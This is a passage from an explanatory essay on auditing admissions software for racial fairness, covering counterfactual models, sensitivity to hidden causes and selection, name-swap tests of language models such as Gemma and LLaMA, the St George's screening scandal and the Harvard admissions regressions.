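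For Alicia, suppose that the errors in grades and test scores follow bell curves, are independent of each other, and have the same spread in both worlds. Suppose also that $\rho$ is the same for grades as for the test. The average white applicant has a total of 2,560. Alicia is 200 points above the average Black applicant, 120 of them from grades and 80 from the test. Her twin's expected total is therefore

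$$2{,}560 + 200\rho$$

The software's admission cutoff is 2,670, so the twin is more likely than not to get in only if $\rho$ exceeds 0.55. The table uses assumed standard deviations of 0.25 for grades and 100 for test scores.

| Cross-world correlation | Twin's expected total | Twin's chance of admission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,760 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 2,720 | 72% |
| 0.55 | 2,670 | 50% |
| 0 | 2,560 | 22% |
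| −1 | 2,360 | 0% |

The original calculation assumed a correlation of 1. Few people would defend a negative correlation, but a value below 1 is easy to imagine. For example, some of Alicia's 80 extra test points may have come from a gifted teacher at her school, and as a white student she might have gone to a different school and never had that teacher.

The result for the whole pool depends much less on the correlation. With these equations, the software admits 2% of Black applicants and 22% of white ones, so the net gap is 20 percentage points whatever the correlation. The flip rate for Black applicants can only range from 20% to 24%. The auditor could be fairly sure how many Black applicants would get a different decision as white applicants without being sure that Alicia is one of them.

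De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, describes the same difficulty in an invented randomised trial of a medicine. Average health is about 7.8 at a dose of 4 and 9.7 at a dose of 6. Three models fit the trial perfectly but give different results for how a patient who took the lower dose and ended up at 5 would have done at the higher dose. If patients keep their rank when the dose changes, this patient would have reached 6.9. If the ranks reverse, the patient would have reached 12.6. The third model has a correlation of about 0.61 between a patient's outcomes at the two doses, which gives 8.0 on average.

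De Lara points out that equations with additive errors always preserve ranks. An auditor who writes Alicia's equations has therefore chosen a cross-world correlation of 1, perhaps without noticing. De Lara proposes that the analyst first estimate the distribution of outcomes under each condition from data, then choose the correlation explicitly. The analyst can then change the correlation without changing the rest of the model.

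### Hidden common causes

Alicia's equations also attribute the whole average difference between Black and white applicants to race. They would be wrong if the auditor had left out something that influenced the record and either influenced race or was associated with it for other reasons. Statisticians call this unmeasured confounding. Suppose fewer Black applicants come from counties with good schools, and the auditor doesn't count county as an effect of race. Alicia and her twin then come from the same county, and the twin's advantage is smaller than the 180-point difference between the groups.

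Alicia was 90 points short of admission. If her unexplained performance carries over completely, hidden causes would have to account for more than half of the estimated 180-point effect of race to reverse the finding. The auditor can judge whether that is plausible by checking how much the recorded causes change the estimate. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) recommends an informal comparison like this. If adding county to the model reduces the estimated effect by 30 points, the twin is still 60 points above the cut-off, so a further hidden cause would have to matter more than twice as much as county. A large drop would also be a warning, because other omitted causes might matter as much as county.

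Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, study hidden causes that affect two entries in a file, such as a talent that raises both grades and test scores. They begin with a causal model that omits the hidden cause and train a predictor that is fair under that model. They then assume that the errors in the two entries have a correlation of $p$, refit the equations, and generate each student's twin from the new version. Their measure of unfairness is the average squared difference between the prediction for a student, $\hat{y}_i$, and the prediction for the twin, $\hat{y}_i'$:

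$$\text{CFU} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat{y}_i - \hat{y}_i'\right)^2$$

An analyst can raise $p$ step by step to find how strong the hidden cause must be before the unfairness becomes unacceptable. Experts on the subject then judge whether a cause that strong could exist.

On the law school data, unfairness rose as soon as $p$ moved away from zero, increased only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose faster. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slight error in their model explains the first rise and that numerical instability explains the last. The fair predictor still had lower unfairness at every level of $p$ than two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that did not. Kilbertus and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, where they predicted employees' health from satisfaction with their job,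 manager and organisation.

These comparisons are less reassuring than they look. For the ordinary predictors, the researchers measured the distance from the fair predictor's output instead of the distance between a person's prediction and their twin's, so an ordinary predictor could get a bad figure just by using more information. The test also leaves out hidden causes associated with race, which are the greater threat to Alicia's result. If the equations were linear, a hidden talent unrelated to race would not change her twin's scores, because the average gap between the groups already determines how far each score shifts. It would matter if the equations were nonlinear, or if a committee excused some causal routes and the auditor had to know how much grades affect test scores.

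### The direction of the arrows and the form of the equations

An auditor who reverses an arrow in the causal graph can pass an unfair predictor. In the example from Ma and colleagues, race affects salary through education, and salary affects what car a person buys. Because cars and salaries are correlated, the auditor might mistakenly draw the arrow from car to salary, so that the car no longer appears to be a descendant of race. Suppose a predictor adds a person's education score to their car score and subtracts one point if they belong to the favoured racial group. In the true model, changing a person's race to the favoured group adds one point to each score, so the prediction rises by one. In the mistaken model, the car score stays the same and the other two changes cancel, so the predictor passes the audit.

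Knowing when each variable was measured rules out some mistakes of this kind, since a test cannot affect grades from the year before it. The data can rule out others, but not all of them. Suppose that school quality and test scores are unrelated among students with the same grades. This could happen if school quality affects grades and grades affect test scores, if test scores affect grades and grades affect school quality, or if grades affect both. The pattern therefore cannot show which of the three causal graphs is correct. With ten variables there are about $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ possible graphs, so nobody can check them one by one.

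Errors in the form of the equations are often easier to detect, because they can produce twins with impossible grades or an unrealistic spread of scores. The auditor can also try a different formula. If being white multiplied scores by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed number of points, Alicia's twin would score about 2,775 rather than 2,760, and the verdict would not change. But a formula that fits each group's scores perfectly can still have the wrong cross-world correlation.

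### Who gets into the applicant pool

If nothing else influences both race and the record, the counterfactual white twins of Black applicants should, as a group, look like the actual white applicants. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, accept this for a randomised trial but not for a typical applicant pool, because the pool contains only people who chose to apply and were able to. They give the example of men who applied to law school in the 1950s, most of whom would probably not have gone to college if they had been born female, and so would have had no college grades to compare.

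Selection can hide an effect of race. Suppose Alicia's equations hold for all students, with the standard deviations used above, but only students with at least a 3.2 and a 1,100 apply. Half of Black students fall below each of those marks, and far fewer white students do, so the Black students who apply are an unusually strong group. Among applicants, the racial gap shrinks from 100 test points to 49, and from 0.2 grade points to 0.09. An auditor who estimated the effect of race from this pool would give Alicia's twin a total of 2,666, four points short of admission. The software would therefore pass in her case, although the true twin's total is 2,760.

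Fawkes and colleagues make a similar point with a disability that halves the time a person can study. Someone who gets as far as applying to law school despite it is probably exceptional, and would have had outstanding results without it. A model fitted to the applicants would instead predict that, without the disability, this person would look like an average applicant who doesn't have it.

Silva replies that a counterfactually fair predictor does recognise such a person. If two applicants have the same score but only one has the disability, and the disability can only lower scores, the disabled applicant would have scored at least as high without it. A predictor that gives credit for a person's scores both with and without the disability must then rate the disabled applicant at least as high as the other. The disabled applicant therefore gets some credit, but the amount still depends on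 the causal model. In the example above, a model fitted to the pool would credit Alicia with 86 points of disadvantage instead of 180.

Fawkes and colleagues ask anyone who uses a standard model to defend one of three claims: that the records cover the whole population, as a census does; that they are a random sample; or that the influences on who gets into the records happen to balance exactly. The third claim is hard to argue for applicants to a law school.

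They also devised a test that can prove a standard model wrong, and applied it to sex in the Adult dataset, 48,842 US census records that fairness researchers often use. Women were about half as likely as men to be included. A standard model would be right only if any given woman would have been about twice as likely to be included had she been a man. But the dataset includes everyone in the census sample who met fixed rules on matters such as earnings and working hours. A woman who met those rules was certain to be included, so being a man could not have doubled her chance. No standard model can therefore give the right twins for these records.

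For the law school records, the test could show that the model is wrong only if, at some combination of grades and scores, more than about 75% of women were included. Failing to find such a group would not show that the model is right. Fawkes and colleagues did not apply the test to race because it assumes that the attribute is close to random at birth, and family education, wealth and neighbourhood already differ by race when a child is born. An auditor can still compare a college's applicants with everyone who took the admissions test, to see whether Black and white students with similar scores apply at different rates.

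### Trying several causal models

Valério and colleagues replace the single graph with a collection of plausible ones. They draw 100 random resamples of the records and use an algorithm to search for graphs consistent with each one. The auditor can forbid certain arrows in advance, such as any arrow into race. They then fit linear equations to every remaining graph, generate a twin from each, and report how much the results vary.

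One test used 1,000 simulated people, each with a protected attribute and two other features, to audit three classifiers. The table shows one classifier's positive switch rate, the share of unfavourable decisions that become favourable for the twin.

| What the auditor assumed | Average positive switch rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 0–68% |
| Nothing causes the protected attribute | 60% | 50–71% |
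| The attribute does not directly affect the first feature | 0.3% | 0–5% |

The audit was inconclusive, but it became a clear failure under the assumption in the second row and a clear pass under the one in the third. Both assumptions gave fairly narrow ranges, so a narrow range is not evidence that the assumption behind it is true.

A developer can also build the uncertainty into the classifier. Russell, Kusner and colleagues, in *When Worlds Collide* (2017), explain why exact fairness under every plausible model is too much to ask. Each model gives an applicant a different twin, and the classifier would have to treat all of them alike. With enough models, only a classifier that gives everyone the same output would pass. They therefore allow a small gap $\delta$, and a small probability $\eta$ of exceeding it:

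$$P\Big(\big|\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a} - \hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}\big| \le \delta \;\Big|\; X = x, A = a\Big) \ge 1 - \eta$$

The condition must hold under every causal model on a list. Training penalizes the classifier whenever the gap exceeds $\delta$ in any of them.

Russell and colleagues tried this on the law school data with Kusner and colleagues' two models, one with additive errors and one with hidden knowledge. They used the weakest penalty that satisfied the condition for 95% of students under both models. Predictions became less accurate as the permitted gap shrank, but the developer could choose a predictor between the ordinary one and one that predicts the same grade for every student.

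An auditor can use the same condition as a test by requiring the software to pass under every model on the list. Russell and colleagues advise against averaging over the models, because the average could hide a large violation in one of them. The test covers only the listed models, however. Both law school models assume that race shares no hidden causes with grades or test scores, so a predictor that passes under both could still fail if that assumption is wrong.

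*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) describes two newer methods of this kind. Singh and colleagues weight each graph by how well it fits the data, while Chikahara groups variables into clusters and learns only the arrows between clusters. Neither method requires structural equations, but both assess the effects of interventions, so they don't produce a twin for a particular applicant. Weighting also can't help choose between graphs that fit the data equally well.

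### Bounds instead of a single figure

When several models fit the data, an auditor can report the lowest and highest values they allow, which is called partial identification. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, do this without assuming linear equations. They sort each variable into a few categories, so a limited number of background types can represent every possible model. They then sample thousands of models that agree with the data and report the range that contains 95% of the results.

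An audit applied the method to COMPAS, a program that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend, to estimate how women's chance of a high score would change if they were men. For women with few earlier offences and a misdemeanour charge, being male would raise the chance by between 8 and 47 percentage points. For those with a felony charge, the effect lay between a fall of 6 points and a rise of 31, so the audit couldn't determine whether being male would raise or lower the chance.

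The 95% range includes uncertainty from having a small sample, which more data would reduce, and uncertainty between models that fit equally well, which more data would not. The range also depends on the starting probabilities the researchers chose, because these affect how often each of those models is sampled. Rho and colleagues suggest using the lowest and highest sampled values to approximate the worst case. Those values would be safer to use than the 95% range if a college wanted to claim that its software had passed.

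Two studies of the same Florida defendants show how much the result for race can depend on the causal graph. Valério and colleagues trained three classifiers to predict reoffending, assuming that race could affect a defendant's criminal record and that there were no hidden common causes. Under these assumptions, between 27% and 42% of the white defendants predicted not to reoffend would have received the opposite prediction if they were Black, and the ranges around these estimates were very narrow. Rho and colleagues later allowed hidden common causes, and their search produced a graph with no causal route from race to the COMPAS score. On that graph, the score is counterfactually fair with respect to race, and hidden common causes account for the whole difference of about 25 percentage points between Black and other defendants in the chance of a high score.

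The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, because they audited different predictors and grouped defendants differently. Still, a court would get a very different impression of the effect of race in these records depending on which study it read. Rho and colleagues consider the difference unfair even though it is not causal on their graph. An admissions committee would also have to decide what to do about a gap that its auditor attributed to hidden causes instead of race.

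### What an audit should report

An audit report should include the causal graph and the reasons for including or omitting each arrow, because leaving an arrow out is also an assumption. It should also give the range of results across the models the auditor considers plausible. The report should give this range separately for the pool and for any applicant who has complained, because, as Alicia's case shows, the pool's result can be robust to the choice of model even when an individual's is not.

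The report should then state which assumption, if wrong, would reverse the finding, and how wrong it would have to be. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes a general procedure of allowing larger and larger violations of an assumption and recalculating the bounds until they no longer support any conclusion. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) gives an example. It judges a system non-compliant if its measured harm is above 0.05. Even under the strongest hidden confounding it considered, the lower end of the 95% interval was about 0.21, so the system was still judged non-compliant.

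An auditor should also vary the assumptions together. If hidden causes account for $c$ of the 180 points between the groups, the expected total for Alicia's twin is

$$2{,}560 - c + 200\rho$$

With $c = 40$ and a correlation of 1, the total is 2,720, and the twin gets in. With no hidden causes and a correlation of 0.7, it is 2,700, and the twin probably gets in. With both $c = 40$ and a correlation of 0.7, the expected total is 2,660, and the twin is more likely to be rejected than admitted. An auditor who changed only one assumption at a time would have told the college that the finding was safe.

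## Auditing screening systems by swapping the race signal in an application

An auditor who can submit applications to a system can avoid most of these assumptions by testing a narrower question, whether the system responds to the signal of race in the file. The auditor swaps the name or stated race and checks whether decisions change more than they do when the same file is submitted twice. This test requires no causal graph, structural equations or cross-world correlation.

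### The screening program at St George's

In November 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, walked past an office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications into the school's screening program. Collier (2020), in *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder*, recalls seeing questions on the screen about the applicant's gender and ethnicity. He asked Evans to enter the applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19. He then asked Evans to enter the same applicant as female and non-Caucasian, and the score rose to 37. Higher scores were worse, and Evans told him that the first version would get an interview and the second a rejection.

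Collier had changed sex and race together, so his test could not show how much of the 18-point difference came from each. He and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race relations law, which then held an inquiry. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the commission found that a non-European name could worsen an applicant's score by 15 points and that being a woman worsened it by 3 points on average, which adds up to Collier's 18. IEEE Spectrum describes these points as subtracted, but Collier's account implies that the program added them.

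An auditor today would submit four versions of the application. If the inquiry's figures applied exactly to this applicant, the scores would have been:

| | European name | Non-European name |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 19 | 34 |
| Woman | 22 | 37 |

The two extra versions would also show whether the race and sex penalties are just added together. A program with a 10-point penalty for race, a 3-point penalty for sex and an extra 5-point penalty for non-European women would have given Collier the same two scores.

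Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean, had written the program to reproduce the judgements of the staff who screened applications, including his own. By 1979 its decisions matched theirs 90–95% of the time, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial screening. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, points out that the program therefore reflected bias already present in the school's selection and added none. The application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview because of their sex or race. That is 3% of all applicants, but the share must have been higher among those the program penalised, since white men could not lose points for either.

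Earlier checks had failed to stop this. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. According to IEEE Spectrum, staff who reviewed it later noticed rules about names and birthplaces, but Franglen assured them that the rules had a marginal effect on selection, a claim that anyone with access to the program could have tested in a few minutes.

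The make-up of the student body did not reveal the bias either. According to the editorial, 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) explains how the school could penalise these applicants and still enrol so many. Some who failed to get a place by the usual route were admitted on their grades through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill the places left after exam results. Of the school's non-Caucasian students, 37% had entered this way, compared with 11% of its Caucasian students.

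### Running the test on a language model

The St George's program gave points for particular facts, so a few swaps were enough to reveal its penalties. A language model has no list of points to read, and changing the name may change its output for one application but not for another. An auditor therefore has to test many applications and record the conditions under which the output changes.

*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) adapts the standard format for software tests to these audits. For each test, the auditor records the purpose of the prompt, any conversation before it, the exact inputs, the threshold for passing, and the model's version and settings. Recording the earlier conversation matters because a model can treat the same application differently if another applicant's file is still in the conversation.

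Parziale and colleagues call a model counterfactually fair if it gives the same output for any two inputs that differ only in the protected attribute. Like the matched pairs in Google's course, this definition covers only the direct effect of that attribute.

### Gemma's decisions on invented applicants

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, swapped the race signal in applications given to two small language models, Google's Gemma 2B Instruct and Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct. They invented applicants to 20 universities from the top 100 in the US News rankings. Each profile listed a name, a grade average, and how many campus activities and strong recommendation letters the applicant had. The names came from four lists of 100, one each for Asian, Black, Latino and white applicants. The model had to answer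 "Yes" or "No" to whether the university should admit the applicant.

To summarise the results, they defined a measure called BiasScore:

$$\text{BiasScore} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\big(\{D(q_i, r) : r \in \text{Race}\}\big)$$

Here $q_i$ is the set of qualifications in profile $i$, $D(q_i, r)$ is 1 if the model admits that profile under a name suggesting race $r$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the four decisions. A profile contributes 0 if all four decisions agree, about 43 if one differs from the other three, and 50 if they split evenly.

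Gemma's BiasScore was 13.54, which implies that between 27% and 31% of profiles got a different decision under at least one of the four names. The model admitted 62% of profiles under white names, 58% under Asian names, 52% under Latino names and 50% under Black names.

These rates explain less than half of the score. If Gemma had always favoured the groups in that order, and so had never admitted the Black version of a profile while rejecting the white one, the BiasScore would have been 5.7. The rest must come from profiles where the decisions did not follow that order. Gemma may have favoured different races for different profiles, or particular names may have affected its decisions for reasons unrelated to race. BiasScore cannot separate these explanations. To measure how much disagreement names cause when race stays constant, an auditor could submit each profile under four names from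 the same racial group and calculate the same score.

Nguyen and Tan write that Gemma admitted 26% more white than Black applicants, and also that the discrepancy was 15%. The first figure is a relative difference and the second is a difference in percentage points. If a model admits 58% of Black applicants and 73% of white applicants, the gap is 15 points, and the white rate is 26% higher. The rates of 50% and 62% above, which appear with their debiasing results, give a slightly smaller gap of 12 points, or about 25%. At a college that admitted only 4% of Black applicants, a 26% higher rate for white applicants would be a gap of about one point, so an audit report should give both admission rates.

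It is unclear how well these results apply to a real college. The prompt told Gemma that the university accepted only 1% of applicants, but the model admitted 55%. Nguyen and Tan also chose their prompts because the models showed racial differences on them, which made sense for studying how the bias works inside a model. Their experiment shows that a name alone can change a model's decisions, but not how often this happens in systems that colleges use.

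### Instructions to be fair

The easiest remedy for a college to try is to tell the model not to discriminate. Nguyen and Tan added several such instructions to the end of Gemma's prompt:

| Instruction | BiasScore | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | 55% |
| Do not discriminate by race, gender or religion | 19.60 | 30% |
| The same, adding that it is illegal and unethical | 23.07 | 42% |
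| It is very important that demographic characteristics do not influence the decision | 5.49 | 4% |
| Affirmative action should have no bearing on the decision | 0.00 | 0% |

Two of the instructions made the bias worse. The last instruction produced a perfect BiasScore because Gemma rejected every applicant. LLaMA tended to do the opposite. The plain instruction not to discriminate cut its BiasScore from 14.20 to 0.87 but raised its admission rate by 47 percentage points, so it admitted almost every applicant. An auditor who looked only at BiasScore would have recommended both systems, even though they were useless for selecting applicants.

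Nguyen and Tan then tried to remove the bias from inside the model. A language model converts its prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it transforms layer by layer before it produces an answer. They looked for the part of the activations that represents the race suggested by the name. To find it, they ran the model on two profiles, copied part of the activations from one run into the other, and adjusted which part they copied until the copying had the same effect on the decision as a real change of name. In symbols, the altered activations for the target profile $t$ were

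$$H(t)' = P_R^{\perp} H(t) + P_R H(s)$$

where $s$ is the profile that supplies the race, $P_R$ picks out the part that represents race, and $P_R^{\perp}$ picks out everything else. At the tenth of Gemma's 18 layers, this reproduced the result of a real name swap in up to 85% of test pairs.

Replacing the race part with its average over all four races reduced the BiasScore for admissions by 57%, from 13.54 to 5.75. In a parallel experiment with job applicants, the score fell by about 37%, from 8.55 to 5.31. After the change, Gemma admitted 63% of profiles under Black names and 58% under white names, so the remaining gap favored Black names, the reverse of the original gap. Deleting the race part altogether lowered the admissions BiasScore further, to 2.60, but made the hiring model reject every candidate.

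The repair also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Nguyen and Tan presented the profiles as bulleted lists and applied the averaging they had developed for ordinary sentences, Gemma's admission rate fell from 41% to 4%. A college that made such a repair would have to test the system again whenever it reworded its prompt.

### Names and stated race

The form of the race signal can reverse the result. Nguyen and Tan also gave Gemma profiles that stated the applicant's race and left out the name:

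| Race signal | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, in sentences | 58% | 50% | 52% | 62% |
| Name, in a bulleted list | 42% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Race stated, no name | 68% | 57% | 71% | 19% |

White applicants did best when names signalled race, but far worse than anyone else when the application stated it. The bias against them with stated race was much larger than the bias in their favour with names. Audits that tested only one of these signals would therefore reach opposite conclusions about Gemma, though each would be accurate for the files submitted.

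A college therefore needs to test whichever signals its files contain. If the software receives names but not the answer to the race question, the kind of test in the top row applies. The St George's program used both surname and place of birth, so an auditor who changed only the surname might have left some applicants in the same racial category.

The direction of bias can also differ between models. In the hiring experiment, LLaMA favoured Asian and Latino names and selected 60% more Asian than white applicants, while Gemma favoured white and Asian names. Both models are very small by the standards of late 2026, so an auditor should not assume that a larger system shares either bias or is unbiased.

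### Names that signal class

A name can suggest an applicant's family income as well as race, and a model may respond to both. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, measured how four open models treat signs of income in college applications. They used published statistics from the Common App, an application platform many American colleges share, to generate 30,000 profiles in which richer applicants tended to have higher test scores and more activities. They asked the models to decide on these profiles for 60 institutions, 20 at each of three levels of selectivity.

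The models favoured poorer applicants. Among profiles with similar academic records, the odds of admission were 1.86 to 5.87 times as high for applicants who qualified for a fee waiver, depending on the model. Odds are the chance of admission divided by the chance of rejection, so an applicant with a 10% chance of admission without a fee waiver would have a 17% to 39% chance with one. The models also favoured applicants who were the first in their family to go to college. Less direct signs of wealth slightly favoured richer applicants. Moving up one fifth in the income ranking of the applicant's ZIP code raised the odds by 3–8%, and applicants from private high schools did slightly better than those from public ones.

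In one setting, Gemma 2 admitted 27% of the poorest fifth of applicants to the most selective colleges, more than four times its rate for the richest fifth, even though both groups were in the top fifth academically.

Suppose a typically Black name lowers an applicant's chance of admission by six percentage points because of race, but also leads the model to infer a lower income, which raises the chance by four. A name swap would show a loss of only two points. If the inferred income instead lowered the chance, as a poorer ZIP code did, the two losses would add up. The profiles in the study had no names, and the prompt told the models not to infer missing details, so whether these models infer income from a name remains untested.

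An auditor can test whether a name's effect comes from assumptions about income by changing the name and the fee waiver separately. If the name matters less once every file states whether the applicant qualifies for a waiver, part of its effect probably came from those assumptions. This does not settle whether that part should count as racial discrimination. A college that penalised applicants because it assumed that Black families were poor would still be at fault, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would object to separating that assumption from the perception of race.

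### How many names and how many runs

An audit that compares one Black name with one white name cannot distinguish race from the peculiarities of those two names. Suppose the effects of individual names within a racial group have a standard deviation of $\sigma_N$, and the effect of a swap varies from file to file with a standard deviation of $\sigma_F$. If the auditor uses $k$ names for each race and spreads them evenly over $n$ files, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly

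$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_N^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_F^2}{n}}$$

With invented values of 5 percentage points for $\sigma_N$ and 40 for $\sigma_F$, an audit of 10,000 files with one name per race has a standard error of about 7 points. Even a 10-point gap could then result from the particular names chosen. Adding files would barely reduce the standard error, but using 100 names per race would reduce it to 0.8 points.

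The auditor also has to submit each version more than once, because a model's answers can vary randomly. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) did this in a study of hiring, in which four models summarised invented résumés for a recruiter. The study used 320 first names, 40 for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for each combination, and the models processed every version twice. The researchers set the models to always pick the most probable next word, but even with this setting the outputs can still differ.

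To compare two summaries, they divided the number of words the summaries shared by the number of different words in both together. They then subtracted the average similarity between repeated runs with the same name from the average similarity between runs with different names:

$$\Delta = J_{\text{across}} - J_{\text{within}}$$

If names make no difference, $\Delta$ should be about zero. It was negative for all four models, so changing the name altered the wording more than chance did, though only slightly. The average length and tone of the summaries hardly differed between groups. The factual sentences mostly stayed the same, and most of the variation was in the sentence that judged how well the candidate fitted the job. The largest differences occurred in a small number of cases.

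When a language model then made hiring decisions from the summaries, the name could change the decision without consistently favouring any group. An auditor who compared only average hiring rates could miss this. The same could happen at a college where one program summarises an essay and a person or another program scores the summary. The auditor should test the swap on the whole process as well as on each stage, since small differences in wording may matter only when someone acts on them.

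This 2026 study tested GPT-4o-mini and three open models, all well behind the leading systems of late 2026. An auditor needs to test the version the college uses and repeat the test when the supplier updates it.

### Realistic applications

The flip rate depends on which applications the auditor uses, even if the effect of names on scores stays the same. A name that lowers an applicant's score by three points changes the decision only for people within three points of the cut-off. If 12% of the auditor's invented applicants are that close but only 4% of real applicants are, the audit's flip rate will be three times the true rate.

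Nguyen and Tan drew grades, activities and letters at random from their full ranges, so an applicant to a leading university could have a grade average of 1.2, eight activities and three strong letters. The profiles in the Common App study are more plausible because their entries correlate as they do in real applications. A college can create even more plausible profiles by using its own past applications with new names.

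*Bias in the Tails* raises the objection that real résumés differ in education, experience and writing style. Real application files differ in the same ways, which is a serious problem for an auditor who compares one applicant with another. It matters less in a signal swap, which compares each file only with another version of itself. The larger difficulty is that a real file may contain signs of race in many places.

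An audit should also have the software produce the same output it produces in actual use, including any written explanations. In the Common App study, Llama 3.1 rejected nearly everyone when it had to answer with a single word, but admitted applicants at plausible rates when it also had to give a short justification. An audit of the one-word version would have found almost no changed decisions, because the model admitted almost no one. Asking for a justification also generally reduced the influence of fee waivers and first-generation status on the other models' decisions.

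### Essays that reveal race

An auditor who changes the name on an application form has to replace it everywhere else it appears, which may include recommendation letters, transcripts and email addresses. Lumb and Vail (2000) faced a similar problem when they studied anonymous shortlisting at the Leeds school of medicine, which required deleting every reference to name and nationality from 2,047 applications.

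Essays are harder. An applicant may write about a Black church, a grandmother's emigration from Jamaica or being the only Latino student in a physics class. If the auditor changes only the name, the essay still signals the original race, and the swap may then underestimate how much the software responds to race. Suppose a model admits applicants at these invented rates:

| | White-sounding name | Black-sounding name |
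|---|---|---|
| Essay mentions "a church youth group" | 40% | 34% |
| Essay mentions "a Black church youth group" | 35% | 34% |

An applicant loses six percentage points when the name is changed in the top row, but only one in the bottom row, because the essay there already indicates the applicant's race. An auditor who swapped names only in files with revealing essays might pass this model.

As in the table, the auditor can change both the name and the phrase in the essay that indicates race. This works when the essay mentions race in passing, but not when it is about the applicant's experience of race. Rewriting that essay for a white applicant would also change what it shows about the applicant's character, so any difference in score could come from the new content. The auditor can leave such essays out, but the results then apply only to applicants whose essays are not about race.

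An auditor can test how much the rest of a file reveals about race by removing the names from a sample of files and having a separate model guess each applicant's race. If the model guesses well, a small effect from swapping names is weak evidence that the software ignores race, because other details in the file still indicate it. The same check is useful for a college that hides names from its software, since swapping names can't change that software's output except through random variation.

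### What a pass leaves open

Even a large audit that finds no changed decisions cannot rule out a rare effect. If an auditor swaps the race signal in $n$ randomly chosen applications and no decision changes, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate of changed decisions is about $3/n$. For 300 applications, that limit is 1%, or 500 people at a university with 50,000 applicants.

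More fundamentally, the swap tests only the direct effect of perceived race. Suppose St George's had replaced its 15-point penalty for non-European names with a 15-point penalty for applicants from certain London schools where most pupils belonged to ethnic minorities. Collier could have swapped the name and ethnicity on every application without changing any scores. Many of the same people would still have lost their interviews. If their race had influenced which school they attended, they would have been interviewed had they been of another race.

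## Estimating the effect of race from past decisions: the Harvard case

A signal swap needs a system that will score the same application twice. An auditor who has only the records of a college's past decisions has to estimate how those decisions would have differed had the applicants been of another race. Two economists did this for Harvard College in a lawsuit over its treatment of Asian American applicants. People, not software, made Harvard's decisions, but this is the most closely contested estimate of its kind. It also matters for software, because developers train classifiers on past decisions, as the builders of GRADE did, and a classifier can learn whatever effect race had on them.

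Students for Fair Admissions, a group opposed to affirmative action, sued Harvard in 2014. It hired Peter Arcidiacono of Duke University to analyse the records, and Harvard hired David Card of the University of California, Berkeley. Both used data on about 150,000 domestic applicants to the classes of 2014 to 2019. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2019) called the statistics perhaps the most important evidence in the case. The dispute was about Asian American and white applicants, since Harvard acknowledged that it gave Black and Hispanic applicants an advantage.

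### Changing the race term

Each economist fitted a logistic regression, the kind of formula behind GRADE, to Harvard's decisions and included a term for race. Each then estimated the effect of race by changing that term, keeping the rest of the applicant's file the same, and converting the new total into a chance of admission.

Courthouse News' *Key Researcher Testifies in Harvard Admissions Trial* reports Arcidiacono's example of an Asian American applicant with a 25% chance of admission, who would have a 36% chance if white, 77% if Hispanic and 95% if Black.

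Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2022), in *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions*, later published the method in full. In their preferred model, being Asian American lowers the total by 0.466 for a man whom Harvard did not classify as disadvantaged. If his chance of admission is $p$, his chance as a white applicant is

$$p' = \frac{e^{Z + 0.466}}{1 + e^{Z + 0.466}}, \qquad Z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

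Without the penalty, a man's 25% chance of admission becomes 34.7%, and a 1% chance becomes 1.6%. The penalty for women is about half as large, so a woman's 25% chance becomes 29.7%.

The average change for Asian American applicants is 1.02 percentage points. Harvard admitted 5.19% of them, so their admission rate would rise by about 19%. Most applicants' chances would barely change. The average chance rises by 0.02 points among the half with the weakest files, and from 41.7% to 47.9% among the strongest tenth. Across roughly 40,000 Asian American applicants in six years, one point amounts to about 400 offers. The model estimates only chances, so it cannot identify who would have received those offers or show how the essay or the committee's discussion would have differed for a particular applicant's twin.

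The calculation measures a direct effect of race, because it holds grades, test scores and most of Harvard's own ratings fixed. The result depends heavily on which factors are held fixed. The table shows the race term in four of the published models, where a negative figure means a penalty for Asian Americans.

| What the model holds fixed | Race term |
|---|---|
| Family background, region, intended subject and similar facts | +0.06 |
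| The same, plus grades and test scores | −0.43 |
| The same, plus school, neighbourhood and most of Harvard's ratings | −0.47 |
| The same, plus the personal rating | −0.33 |

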